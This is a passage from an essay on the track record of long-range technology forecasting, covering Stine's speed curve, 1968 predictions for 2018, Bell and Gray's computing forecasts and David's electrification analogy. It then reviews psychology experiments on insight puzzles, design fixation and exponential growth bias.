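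RAND's experts come closest to fitting the view that forecasters are too timid. Nineteen of the events they forecast happened, on average about six years earlier than predicted, but another 39 had not happened at all. Leaving out events that had not happened makes any group of forecasters look more timid than it was. The same applies to the full sample, which had 187 such events. Some of those forecasts were about things like population or economic growth, where a miss could be in either direction, but if a technology still hasn't arrived years after its forecast date, the forecast overestimated the pace of change.

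The other evidence mostly points the same way. Kahn and Wiener forecast 33 years ahead, which is surely the long run, and fewer than half of the innovations they predicted arrived on time. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts were also slightly too optimistic at long horizons. Electronics is the main exception, since Kay says a projection from 1966 would have underestimated it. The saying may have become popular because the people who repeat it are usually thinking of computers.

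A defender could reply that Amara was talking about the effects of technologies rather than their arrival dates. These studies didn't measure effects, so the reply may be correct. The saying is also hard to refute because it doesn't specify when the short run ends, so a defender can say that the long run hasn't started yet.

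## Earlier uses of the argument and how they turned out

People have used the argument from past change for so long that some of the dates they forecast for have passed. G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer, applied it to speed in 1961. A group of experts applied it to almost everything in 1968, and two computer scientists applied it to computing in 1997. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used forty years of the history of electric power to argue that large effects can take decades to appear, so past change can also be a reason for patience.

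### Stine's speed curve

Stine had good reason to think that forecasters were too timid. In early 1958, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions and predicted that the first person would reach orbit between 1970 and 1980. Two years later it changed this to the end of 1961 and predicted a moon landing between 1967 and 1969, and it was right about both. An editor lists these forecasts in the introduction to *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, an abridged reprint of Stine's essay. According to a mailing-list post, *PREDICTION* (Sullivan, 1996), the essay first appeared in May 1961 as "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative".

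For each date, Stine plotted the fastest speed at which people could travel. The table uses his dates and speeds, with the last two speeds converted to miles per hour. The last column shows the average time speed took to double since the row above.

| Fastest way to travel | Date | Miles per hour | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 30,000 BC | 10 | |
| Horse | 2000 BC | 30 | about 18,000 years |
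| Ship | 1800 | 40 | about 9,000 years |
| Train | 1905 | 128 | 63 years |
| Aeroplane | late 1930s | 500 | 17 years |
| Aeroplane | 1952 | about 1,300 | 10 years |
| Spacecraft in orbit | 1961 | about 17,500 | 2.4 years |

In exponential growth the doubling time stays the same, but here it gets shorter in every row. Stine noticed that his curve still bent upwards on graph paper that turns exponential growth into a straight line. He gives no equation, but a simple one comes close to his result. Suppose the next doubling takes 2.4 years and each one after that takes 11 percent less time than the one before. Even an endless series of doublings then takes only

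2.4 + 2.4 × 0.89 + 2.4 × 0.89² + … = 2.4 / (1 − 0.89) = 21.8 years

so speed becomes infinite in late 1982, after passing the speed of light in 1979. Stine wrote that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982" and worried that this might be too conservative.

He thought other curves were heading the same way. He expected that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. He also thought that one person would control as much energy as the sun gives out by 1981, and that the Earth would not have room for everybody early in the next century.

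The crew of Apollo 10 set the actual speed record on 26 May 1969, while returning from the moon. NASA gives their speed as 24,791 miles per hour, and Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed achieved by humans* gives 24,816. The Artemis II crew came close in April 2026, re-entering the atmosphere at 24,664 miles per hour after flying around the moon, according to the officials cited in Dawn's *Artemis astronaut describes charring on heat shield* (2026). The mission's pilot, Victor Glover, said the onboard screens had shown 29,839 and that NASA might release a new number. But that June, Ars Technica's *The fastest humans in the galaxy just got a spiffy patch* (2026) still gave the lower figure and counted only the three Apollo 10 astronauts as faster. On these figures, the record has risen by about 40 percent since 1961, or half a doubling in sixty-five years.

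The two missions flew fifty-seven years apart at almost the same speed because gravity largely set it. A capsule falling to Earth from as far away as the moon arrives at roughly 25,000 miles per hour, even with modern computers. NASA (2026) reported that Artemis II's speed on entry was within one mile per hour of its prediction. Going much faster would take extra fuel and make the capsule hotter on entry. Uncrewed craft have gone faster. The Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 miles per hour in 2024, according to Felton in *Artemis II Was Expected To Break Several Records, But Afterwards?*. It also got most of its speed from gravity, by diving towards the sun after several passes by Venus.

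### What Stine's readers could have noticed

A careful reader in 1961 could have found the problem with the curve in Stine's own account. He wrote that the speed of each new device rose sharply and then levelled off at a practical limit, and that aeroplanes had already begun to level off. The curve could therefore keep rising only if somebody invented something faster than a rocket, and he admitted that he had no idea what it would be. He inferred that a breakthrough must be coming because the curve could not keep rising without one, but this assumed that the curve would keep rising.

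The predicted date also depended heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrank. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the one before, instead of 11 percent, speed would become infinite in 2009. If the doubling time stopped shrinking, speed would never become infinite. The last row of the table covers only nine years and the invention of one kind of vehicle, which is far too little evidence to choose between these possibilities.

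Physicists had also known since 1905 that nothing material can travel faster than light. The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick made this objection in an excerpt from his book *The Spike* that he posted online (Broderick (1997), in *STINE*). He calculated that bringing a 100-ton ship to 99.99 percent of the speed of light would take the energy of more than 220 million megatons of explosive. The standard formula gives about 150 million, which is hardly more achievable. Stine's energy curve projected easily enough energy for this, but it was as open to doubt as the speed curve it would have supported.

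Broderick says Stine had joined four or five separate histories. Trains did not develop from horses, and the speed of either does not show when someone will build the next form of transport. Kurzweil's "cascade of S-curves" also depends on a new technology arriving each time an existing one levels off, though in computing this has happened so far.

The forecast about life expectancy failed for a different reason. In a hypothetical village where 20 of every 100 babies die soon after birth and everyone else lives to 70, life expectancy is 56. If doctors save all the babies, it rises by 14 years to 70. With no infant deaths left to prevent, gaining another 14 years requires keeping seventy-year-olds alive until they are 84, which is much harder. Much of the gain before 1961 came from saving the young. American life expectancy was about 70 when Stine wrote and about 79 in 2024, a rise of about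 a seventh of a year per year, while Stine's forecast needed a full year per year. Nobody can strictly refute the forecast yet, because people born after 2000 are still in their twenties at most, but some of them have already died of illnesses.

Stine says that Air Force officers drew an earlier version of the curve in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, which is when the first satellite went up. But engineers were already building large rockets in 1953, and those rockets had plenty of room to improve. In 1961 Stine extended the line beyond any machine anyone was building. Broderick thinks Stine was being deliberately provocative, and notes that in a 1986 sequel Stine left out his wildest trends and predicted only that people in a hundred years would be numerous, rich and largely in control of nature.

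### 2018 as seen from 1968

The Foreign Policy Association, an American organisation, marked its fiftieth anniversary with *Toward the year 2018* (1968), in which thirteen experts tried to look fifty years ahead. The Baker City Herald's *Emotion vs. science in the role of nuclear power* (2018), by a columnist who owns a copy, lists topics well beyond computing, including weapons, space, weather, energy, food, population and the oceans.

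Technology had changed enormously in the fifty years before the forecasters wrote. In 1918 hardly anyone had flown, and television and antibiotics did not exist. By 1968 astronauts were about to land on the moon. A reader quoted in Greenspun's *It is easy to predict the future of computing* thought the forecasters had simply assumed that this rate of change would continue, when in fact "progress slowed down rather a lot."

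The pages on communication have aged best. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, the laboratory of the American telephone company, wrote them. Siljak (2018), in *What did 2018 look like in 1968?*, went through his chapter and found a good deal that came true:

- terminals that would make sending text almost as easy as telephoning
- editing on a computer without retyping the page
- television sent by satellite straight to people's homes
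- light signals carrying very heavy traffic between distant places
- cheap communication, whether people were sending speech, text, pictures or data

Another contributor, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, expected that by 2018 people would be able to find out anything about anyone without leaving their desks. In WSHU's *What Scientists Predicted 2018 Would Look Like 50 Years Ago* (2018), a radio interview with the historian Jill Lepore, the presenters say the book also predicted pocket computers. Pierce's forecasts about portable machines were less accurate. He wanted to reserve radio for ships, aeroplanes, cars and people on the move, which is close to how people use it now, but Siljak found no mention of mobile phones or the internet in his chapter.

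The book was much less accurate about other subjects. WSHU's presenters say it was wrong about a universal language and about controlling the climate. Greenspun adds that it wrongly predicted that breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, would become popular. The cost of nuclear power rose while the cost of electronics fell, so a forecast that assumed both would keep advancing was bound to be partly wrong. The reader who complained that progress slowed down was right about many of the book's subjects but wrong about computing, where costs fell faster after 1985 than before.

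Pierce's good pages drew on facts about particular machines, which he knew because he worked where engineers were developing them. Bell Labs had introduced push-button dialling in 1963, and Pierce realised that the tones could also send instructions to a distant computer. He had done much of the early work on communication satellites. Others who knew the field drew on such facts too and expected similar things. In *The Computer in Your Future* (Ware, 1967), the RAND engineer Willis Ware predicted small, cheap, easy-to-use computers and a single cable carrying voice, video, newspapers and data into each home.

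Inside knowledge also misled Pierce, making him too optimistic about one technology and too pessimistic about others. He expected the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen that Bell Labs was developing, to spread rapidly in the early 1970s. It failed because it was expensive and, as Siljak points out, most of the people a buyer wanted to see didn't own one. Video calls became ordinary only after people already had computers, and then phones, that could make them. Pierce also doubted that computers would ever understand speech or translate well, and once called most people in speech recognition "mad scientists and untrustworthy engineers". Phones now do both well enough for simple exchanges between people who speak different languages.

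In the WSHU interview, Lepore complains that the authors foresaw many of the machines but assumed they would be wonderful. Pool did raise the conflict between knowledge and privacy, and asked whether people should do everything that computers would allow. In her view, the rest mostly treated new devices as cures for hunger, inequality or political division. She would ask historians and activists about 2068 instead of scientists. They might notice more of the social problems, though it isn't obvious that they would better predict which machines will exist.

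### Bell and Gray's next fifty years

Gordon Bell and Jim Gray, computer scientists at Microsoft, used the argument much more carefully in *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997). They based their forecast for the fifty years to 2047 on the fifty years since the transistor was invented in 1947. They noted that processing speed, storage and transmission were all growing by about 60 percent a year, or a hundredfold every decade.

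From this they concluded that it was "safe" to expect computers in 2047 to be at least 100,000 times as powerful as those of 1997, and that the figure would be 10 billion if growth of 60 percent a year continued throughout. They justified the lower figure with transistor counts. An industry plan expected 450 times as many transistors on a chip by 2010, and after that only 16 percent growth a year would be needed to reach 100,000.

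Chips on sale in 2024 provide a check on both paths a little over halfway through the forecast period. For that year, the cautious path gives about 3,600 times as many transistors as in 1997 (450 × 1.16¹⁴), and the fast path gives about 325,000 times as many (1.6²⁷). Intel's Pentium II of 1997 had 7.5 million transistors. Apple's M4 of 2024 has 28 billion, about 3,700 times as many. Each of the two large chips in Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced the same year, has 104 billion, about 14,000 times as many. The cautious path has held up well so far, while continuing the 1997 trend gives a figure twenty to ninety times too high.

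The individual forecasts did not all go the same way.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A memory chip holding 8 gigabytes | 2010 | Samsung announced one holding 4 gigabytes in 2023 |
| Copper telephone wires carrying 5 to 20 million bits a second | 2007 to 2022 | Right, and the average mobile connection passed 100 million in 2025 |
| A disc the size of a CD holding 20 gigabytes | 2000 | Blu-ray, holding 25, went on sale in 2006 |
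| An affordable computer doing 100 trillion operations a second | about 2030 | A graphics card released by Nvidia in 2025 does about 105 trillion |
| Speech control in everything electronic, including toys and heating | 2010 | Later, and still missing from most toasters |

The memory forecast, which came from the industry plan, was furthest off. It required capacity to double about every 1.4 years from the 8-megabyte chip of 1996, whereas the chip of 2023 implies a doubling every three years. A memory cell holds a small electric charge, and engineers struggled to keep shrinking the cell without losing the charge. The processing forecast did better for tasks that split into many small pieces. Bell and Gray chose 100 trillion operations because a computer would need about that many to draw the film *Toy Story* as fast as an audience watches it. Each frame had taken seven hours to draw, and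 film runs at 24 frames a second, so the computer had to be 7 × 3,600 × 24, or about 605,000, times faster. Thousands of small processors on a graphics card can each draw part of the picture, so designers could keep adding processors after individual ones stopped getting much faster. A graphics card isn't a general-purpose computer, so the forecast was right only for tasks of this kind.

The disc forecast shows how a performance trend can lose its importance. Bell and Gray expected a disc to hold 20,000 gigabytes by 2047. Engineers may still build one, but most people now watch films over the internet, and many new laptops have no disc drive.

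Bell and Gray were unusually open about their own forecasting record. In 1975 Bell forecast that a million-dollar computer would sell for $8,000 in 1997. He was about right, but he did not foresee that people would buy 100 million personal computers a year. In 1960 he gave up speech research because he thought useful progress would take twenty years, and it took nearly twice as long. They concluded that his hardware forecasts tended to be too cautious and his software forecasts too optimistic. In 1991 Bell also wrote about the future of computing without predicting the spread of the internet.

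Other people's forecasts followed the same pattern. In 1969, a navy panel expected some kind of spoken input or output to be in common use by 1978. In a 1962 special issue of an engineering journal, contributors looked fifty years ahead. One of them correctly predicted shopping and education at home. He also expected food and medicine to arrive by pipeline, and a small memory pack to hold 10²⁰ bits, about as much as 100 million Pixel phones.

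Bell and Gray's forecasts about computer use were harder to score than their hardware numbers. They were "quite certain" that within ten years users would spend at least a quarter of their time "telepresent", which meant dealing with others at a distance. If email and text chat count, as their definition suggests, many office workers probably did. If they meant video, it took much longer, and was finally brought about by a pandemic that no one could have predicted from trends in computing. They also calculated that a lifetime of heard speech, stored as text, would take 15 gigabytes. The Pixel could hold eight times that much. Bell later spent years recording much of his own life, but few people did the same.

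Bell and Gray were too pessimistic in at least one case. They thought it unlikely that a computer could pass as a person in a visual conversation within fifty years. In 2024, twenty-three years before their deadline, a finance worker in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with colleagues who turned out to be computer-generated. Human criminals were running the deception, so this isn't quite what Bell and Gray had in mind.

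Bell and Gray's best defence against misusing the argument is their explanation of why cars did not keep pace with computers. People in the chip industry liked to say that if cars had improved like chips, everyone would drive a Rolls-Royce that went a million miles an hour and cost 25 cents. Bell and Gray explain that computers work by moving electrical signals, while most of the physical world consists of objects with mass, which obey Newton's laws of motion. They were therefore less sure about household robots. They asked whether a general-purpose robot that could handle brooms and stoves was possible in the time available, and guessed that helpful appliances would come first.

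### Forty years of electric factories

By the late 1980s American firms had bought many computers, yet output per hour was growing slowly. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that a visitor to American factories in 1900 could have said the same about electricity.

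The first central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving machinery in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and the big gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, roughly four decades after the first power stations. David estimated that the spread of motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in that decade.

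The delay had a physical explanation. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long iron shaft, usually under the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The whole system turned even if only one person was working. Long shafts wasted power, so owners built compact factories several storeys high, with floors and ceilings strong enough for the equipment. They placed machines to suit the shafts, so in a furniture factory the heavy saw might stand near the engine even though the timber arrived at the other end of the building.

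At first, factory owners who bought electric motors changed very little. Many used group drive, in which a fairly large motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. This saved some power, but the owners kept their belts and buildings.

The larger gains came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. A worker could now run one machine without turning all the others, and a repair no longer stopped a whole floor. Without overhead shafts, factories could be light, single-storey buildings with windows in the roof. Managers could also put the saw next to the timber and the other machines in the order people used them. Much of the improvement came from this new layout, which the motors made possible but managers still had to plan.

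An owner with a sound steam-era building had little reason to knock it down. It was already paid for, electricity was expensive until power stations grew larger, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new kind of factory. So the change happened as old factories wore out and new ones opened, much more slowly than motors improved.

David suggested that computers might be at a similar stage. An office that replaced its typewriters with word processors but still printed every memo and filed it in a cabinet was at something like the group drive stage. On this view, the missing productivity gains in 1990 did not show that computers were useless.

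Later events partly support his comparison of computers with electricity. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, and many economists gave computers much of the credit, but it fell back about ten years later. Whether the timing matches electricity's forty years depends on the starting date. The surge came about forty-four years after the first commercial computers of 1951, but only about twenty-four years after the first microprocessor of 1971. Anyone who says that computers followed the forty-year pattern has to justify counting from 1951.

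A long wait for gains from a technology is weak evidence that they will come. The Picturephone had produced none by 1975, and it never did. David's case is stronger than an appeal to patience because he identified what was holding electricity back, and a historian could check whether factories that changed their layout did better. People who repeat the comparison, as many now do about AI, need to identify what is holding the new technology back, as the shaft and the building held back electricity.

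### Causes, performance and use

| Case | Past period | Cause of past change that could continue | What people forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stine | 30,000 BC to 1961 | None identified beyond the rocket | Performance |
| *Toward the Year 2018* | About 1918 to 1968 | Smaller, cheaper electronics, but nothing similar in most other fields | Performance and use |
| Bell and Gray | 1947 to 1997 | Smaller transistors, until they became hard to shrink | Performance and use |
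| David | 1882 to the 1920s | Slow replacement of buildings and habits | Economic effects |

Stine had by far the longest record, about 32,000 years, and made the worst forecast. The length of the record did not help because the causes of progress kept changing, and an engineer can't infer the limits of rockets from those of muscles or steam. Bell and Gray had only fifty years, but one process, the shrinking of components, had driven most of the recent progress, and they could say roughly how much further the industry expected it to go.

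Knowing the cause of a change helped most with forecasting performance. An engineer could use the price of transistors to estimate what a computer would be able to do, but the success of the Picturephone and the talking toaster also depended on what people wanted and what their friends had bought. Pierce seems to have recognised this in *Go or Tell*, an essay about the year 2020. He wrote that people of the past could imagine mechanical travel and electrical communication, but could not have imagined the "scattered yet unified life" that cars, motorways, telephones and television had created.

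Pool foresaw that a researcher could look up almost anyone, but he was thinking of schemes for collecting data. Bell and Gray expected everybody to make videos as well as watch them. But none of the forecasters here seems to have expected people to post their holidays, arguments and medical complaints for strangers to read, on services paid for by advertising. David had no reason to foresee this in 1990, since he was explaining a delay. Stine also missed the simpler possibility that people might stop paying for more speed. The supersonic airliner Concorde carried its last passengers in 2003, and since then the fastest transatlantic flight on sale has been slower than the fastest one in 1976.

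These cases cannot show how often the argument from past change succeeds. People still discuss Stine because he was so wrong and the 1968 book because its computing pages were so good, so neither case is typical. The cases are also hard to count. Stine's essay could be one failure or half a dozen, and a scorer might call the 1968 book a success or a failure depending on whether they start with the chapter on communication or the one on weather. Finding a success rate would require scoring every published use of the argument over a period such as 1950 to 1985.

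## Experiments on imagining what one has not seen

People who say that nobody in 1984 could have pictured a Pixel may be referring to any of three mistakes. The first is assuming a constraint that doesn't exist. Patrick Dixon forecast homes with many landlines because he assumed that a phone belongs to a building. The second is building the future from familiar parts. In 1962, a contributor to an engineering journal expected food and medicine to arrive by pipeline, as water and gas already did. The third is misjudging how growth compounds, which may be why Gordon Bell's hardware forecasts tended to be too cautious.

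Psychologists have studied all three in short laboratory tasks, mostly with students. Nobody had to forecast a technology, so the results don't measure foresight. They can show that a mistake is common and hard to correct, but not how many real forecasts it has spoiled.

### Nine dots and four lines

The phrase "thinking outside the box" is closely associated with a puzzle that has nine dots in three rows of three. The solver must draw four straight lines through all the dots without lifting the pen or retracing a line. The American puzzle-maker Sam Loyd published a version in 1907 with eggs instead of dots. By 1954 an instructor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was using the puzzle to tell graduate students to "go outside the dots", and in 1971 "think outside the box" appeared in print alongside it. Several people have claimed credit for the phrase, and nobody is sure who deserves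 it.

In the solution to the nine-dot puzzle, the first line starts at the top left dot and runs along the top row to one space beyond the last dot. The second runs diagonally down to the left, through the middle dot of the right-hand column and the middle dot of the bottom row, and stops one space below the left-hand column. The third goes straight up that column to the starting dot, and the fourth runs diagonally through the centre to the bottom right dot. Two of the three turns are in empty space outside the square.

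Without help, fewer than 5 percent of people typically solve the puzzle in ten minutes, according to Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution of an insight problem*. Clarke excused Comte's failure of imagination because nobody had yet discovered the facts he needed, but people trying this puzzle have everything they need on the page. In 1930, the psychologist Norman Maier gave the usual explanation, that people see a square and don't want to draw outside it. If that were the only difficulty, most people should succeed once somebody tells them to leave the square.

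Burnham and Davis (1969), in *The nine-dot problem*, tested a dozen versions of the puzzle and found that telling people they could go outside the square helped only marginally, while adding two dots outside it helped dramatically. In a study published in 1981, Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba also told people to leave the square. Ormerod and colleagues point out that many did so and still failed. When Weisberg and Alba also drew the first of the four lines, a much bigger hint, the success rate rose to 62 percent. Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor (2001), in *When insight just won't come*, shaded the page in the shape of the solution. Even when they also told people to break out of the square, performance improved only slightly.

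Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne, in *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations*, suspected that the nine-dot puzzle was hard for several reasons at once, so that removing any one of them would help only a little. In their first experiment, 80 people practised on other dot puzzles that required turns in empty space, and 80 practised on puzzles where every turn was on a dot. Twelve of the first group then solved the nine-dot puzzle, compared with one of the second. In another experiment, seven of the 60 people who learned the shape of the solution solved the puzzle, compared with one of the 60 who learned an irrelevant shape. Both differences were unlikely to be chance, but at least 85 percent of the people who received the useful training still failed.

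Their last experiment combined the two kinds of training and nearly gave away the answer. The researchers told people that the shape they had just learned was the shape of the solution, and that they would have to draw outside the dots and turn in empty space. Of the 30 people who then tried the standard puzzle, 12 solved it. Six others drew outside the square but failed, and the remaining 12 never drew outside it.

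The square does discourage people from drawing outside the dots. When the researchers shifted the top row of dots one place to the right, the solution kept the same shape and number of turns, but the dots no longer formed a square. Of the 30 trained people, 28 drew outside the dots, compared with 18 for the standard puzzle. However, the difference in how many people solved each puzzle was small enough to be chance.

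### Too many lines to choose from

Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich, in *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation*, offer a reason why permission to leave the square helps so little. The number of lines to try inside the square is limited, but a line outside it can stop anywhere, so someone who gives up the false rule faces the new difficulty of searching a potentially infinite number of lines.

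They tested this on 136 people recruited in Munich, who each had ten minutes. One group got the ordinary puzzle. Other groups got dots with small arrows printed inside them to show the direction of the lines. For some of these people, the arrows also showed the dot where three of the lines meet, and some got two extra pale dots outside the square, where the lines turn. The counts below follow from the odds ratios and test results in the paper.

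| Hints | Left the square | Solved the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 34 | 4 of 34 |
| Arrows | 10 of 34 | 9 of 34 |
| Arrows and the meeting point | 15 of 34 | 15 of 34 |
| Arrows, the meeting point and two outside dots | 28 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

Half of those who drew outside the square without hints solved the puzzle, compared with 51 of the 53 who did so with hints. Arrows alone led hardly any more people to draw outside the square, but they greatly helped people who were already drawing outside it, because they narrowed the choice of lines. The comparison rests on only eight people in the group without hints, and the arrows gave away a good part of the answer. Still, the result fits the earlier failures well, since Weisberg and Alba's participants were allowed to draw anywhere but had little idea which lines to try.

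A person who doubts that a phone must belong to a building is in much the same position. They can now imagine the right answer, a phone that people carry, but they can also imagine phones in cars, in wristwatches or in public booths on every corner, or people giving up phones and sending each other text on a television. To choose between these, a forecaster in the 1980s would have needed something like the arrows, such as figures for how quickly radios and batteries were shrinking.

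Ormerod and colleagues explain the puzzle's difficulty differently. They think people draw lines that cross off plenty of dots and look for new ideas only when this stops working. With four lines, ordinary moves inside the square seem to work until about the third line, so people learn too late that they need a different approach. The researchers compared this with a version that allows only three lines, which is possible if the lines slope slightly and the dots are big enough. In that version, people run into trouble almost immediately. Although it sounds harder, 24 of 69 people (35 percent) solved it, compared with 9 of 67 (13 percent) for the usual version.

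After seeing the solution to the three-line puzzle and taking a half-hour break, 42 percent of the first group solved the four-line one. Starting with the four-line puzzle gave no similar advantage on the three-line one. The advantage may have come from the solution people saw rather than from their own failed attempts, but early failure is at least a plausible reason for the gap in the first round.

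If early failure does help, forty-year forecasts are at a disadvantage, because a forecaster may die before anyone notices that an assumption was wrong. Including earlier predictions with dates would help. A person who expects a housework robot by 2066 could say what a robot should be able to do in an ordinary kitchen by 2030, and reconsider the forecast if it can't.

People can also remember the trick to a puzzle and still fail to solve it. In a 2006 study that Ormerod and colleagues describe, 40 people who said they had solved the nine-dot puzzle before tried it again. Sixteen failed in two half-minute attempts, and 13 of those 16 drew lines outside the dots. They remembered that the answer lay outside the square but not what it was. Similarly, someone can learn from the Macintosh that the future will be strange without knowing what it will be like.

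### Animals from other planets

For a 1994 study, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine and draw animals that might live on another planet. The animals they drew consistently had sense organs, limbs for moving or handling things, and matching left and right sides. This was still true when Ward told people to use their wildest imagination and not to worry about whether the animal was believable. He called this structured imagination, meaning that people give a new example of a category the structure of the examples they already know.

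Ward, Patterson and colleagues (2002), in *The role of graded category structure in imaginative thought*, report that earlier studies found the habit in science-fiction authors and design engineers as well as students. People like these authors and engineers wrote many of the old forecasts.

However, the drawings can't show that anyone was wrong, because nobody knows what animals on other planets look like, or whether there are any. Eyes and limbs might be a good guess if the animals live in sunlight and chase their food. Ward measured how closely imagined animals resembled real ones, and a forecast that resembles the present may still be correct. Someone in 1984 who imagined the computer of 2026 as a telephone combined with a small Macintosh would have described the Pixel very well.

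Ward also found that people who said they had started from a particular Earth animal drew creatures that were less unusual than the others' were. This might only mean that less inventive people tend to start from a known animal. To test whether examples themselves restrict people, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, gave examples to one group of psychology students and not to another.

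In the first of three experiments, 94 students had 20 minutes to invent creatures for an uninhabited planet like Earth and another 20 to invent toys. About half saw three examples for a minute and a half before each task. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail, and the example toys all involved a ball, electronics and a lot of physical activity. Students who had seen the example creatures gave tails to 37 percent of their own, compared with 15 percent for students who had not. Seeing examples also raised the share of creatures with antennae from 5 to 17 percent and the share of toys with a ball from 11 to 31 percent. Four legs and electronics became only slightly more common, and those differences could have been due to chance. The examples did not increase the number of ideas students drew, which was about three per task in both groups.

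In a second experiment with 91 students, the effect did not clearly weaken after a 23-minute delay. The students may simply have thought the experimenters wanted designs like the examples. To check this, the researchers divided 80 students into four groups for another creature-design task. They told one group that such examples restrict creativity, adding "Try NOT to restrict your ideas", and asked for designs as different as possible from the examples. They asked another group for designs similar to the examples.

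| Share of creatures with the feature | No examples | Examples | Examples, asked to be different | Examples, asked to be similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antennae | 20% | 21% | 23% | 31% |
| Tail | 16% | 34% | 53% | 62% |
| Four legs | 13% | 20% | 22% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 16% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

The students told to be different drew more tails than those given no such instruction. With only 20 students in each group, the averages of 25 and 33 percent are too close to show that the warning backfired, but there is no sign that it helped. The basic effect, from 16 to 25 percent, was also borderline in this experiment, though the two larger experiments had found it clearly.

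Other researchers have found similar effects with different tasks. In a 1991 study that Smith and colleagues describe, engineering students and professional designers worked on products such as a spill-proof cup and a measuring cup for blind people. Those who saw an example first tended to copy its features, including some that were unsuitable and some that the experimenters had told them not to use. If the example measuring cup had no overflow device, their own designs tended to lack one too. Marsh, Bink and Hicks showed people example creatures whose shared features all suggested hostility. People then invented creatures with hostile features that none of the examples had, so people can pick up a theme from examples as well as details.

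Chrysikou and Weisberg, in *Following the wrong footsteps*, also found that people copied flawed parts of pictured examples in a design task, but instructions meant to prevent this reduced the copying. The evidence on warnings is therefore mixed, and it doesn't support the claim that people can't help copying what they have seen.

The Picturephone looks like a real-world case of fixation, since its engineers assumed that both people would own the same special device. Bell and Gray likewise imagined storage in 2047 as a CD-sized disc that held far more data. Anyone forecasting forty years ahead has seen many more examples than Smith's students had, and for much longer than a minute and a half. That might make fixation stronger, but experienced engineers also have more knowledge to draw on, and a 20-minute laboratory task cannot show which matters more.

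The charge of fixation applies as much to people who make startling forecasts as to sceptics, who are usually the ones accused of being unable to see past the machines they know. The housework robot is modelled on a human servant, built from motors and microchips, and does today's chores in today's kind of home. If Ward is right about imagination, the defender's picture of 2066 is probably too familiar as well, even if the sceptic finds it absurd.

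### Guessing where a curve goes

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known experiment on compounding. They gave people the early figures of a growing series and asked for a later one. In one series, the value after *x* years was e^x, so each figure was about 2.7 times the one before. The series begins 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 when rounded to whole numbers, and its tenth figure is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants guessed less than half the correct value.

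People did expect the series to keep growing, but much too slowly. If the true series is y = e^(bx), it grows by a factor of e^b at each step. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, say that people's answers fitted a smaller factor,

α × e^(βb)

where α was about 1 and β was typically below 0.2. In other words, people used less than a fifth of the exponent. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, someone who continued the series above would use a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22, instead of 2.7. Five more steps from 148 would take them to about 400 instead of 22,000.

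We can apply the same rule to technology, although nobody has tested it over forty years. Computer memory that doubles every two years grows 2²⁰-fold, or about a million-fold, in that time. A person who used a fifth of the exponent would expect 2⁴, or 16-fold. Corn yields that grow by 2 percent a year rise 2.2-fold, and the same person would expect about 1.2-fold. The error is much larger for a fast technology than for a slow one. Exponential growth bias, as psychologists call this error, could therefore help explain why computing in particular surprised people, but it gives no reason to think that people underestimate progress in general.

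Later studies found the same bias in other settings. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on graphs. People extended straight lines accurately, but they underestimated exponential curves whose points had some random scatter, whether they answered by pointing to a place on the graph or by giving a number. *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (2019) reports that people also underestimate how much savings grow, because they treat compound growth as if it added the same amount each year.

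Giving people more of an exponential series doesn't improve their guesses, as the title of Wagenaar and Timmers' paper suggests. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) reports that people made smaller errors when the figures were inverted, so that the series fell instead of rising. Even so, when the falling series was shown as numbers, only about a quarter of people answered correctly. For computing, inverting the figures would mean showing the cost of a calculation instead of the number of calculations per dollar.

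In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) found that the bias in judging exponential growth was much smaller when they described growth by its doubling time instead of its growth rate. This makes sense, since it is easier to count twenty doublings than to work out forty years of growth at 41 percent a year in your head.

A calculator helps only with arithmetic errors, which Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguish from conceptual ones, such as not understanding how exponential growth works. People also have no reason to use a calculator if they don't suspect a mistake, and the same paper found that people greatly overestimated how accurate their answers were, even though the experiment paid for performance.

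These experiments don't show whether a low forecast for a real technology is a mistake. In the laboratory, the right answer is whatever the formula gives, so the series can't level off, but real technologies can. Schonger and Sele note that most or all of the real processes they have in mind run into limits, and that an S-curve may suit the long run better. A person who saw how quickly air travel was speeding up in 1958 and guessed that it would be only slightly faster in 1998 would have looked like a victim of the bias, but even that guess would have been too optimistic. A low forecast can come from failing to compound the growth or from expecting it to stop, and the experiments give no way to distinguish the two.

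This makes it hard to find a definite case of the bias among old forecasts. Bell thought his hardware forecasts had been too cautious, but he knew the growth rates and could do the sums, so he may instead have doubted that the rates would last. Professional forecasters generally use formulas or graph paper and should be less prone to the bias than students guessing by eye. Stine had no trouble with compounding when he plotted human speed, and his forecast would have been much better if he had underestimated its effect.

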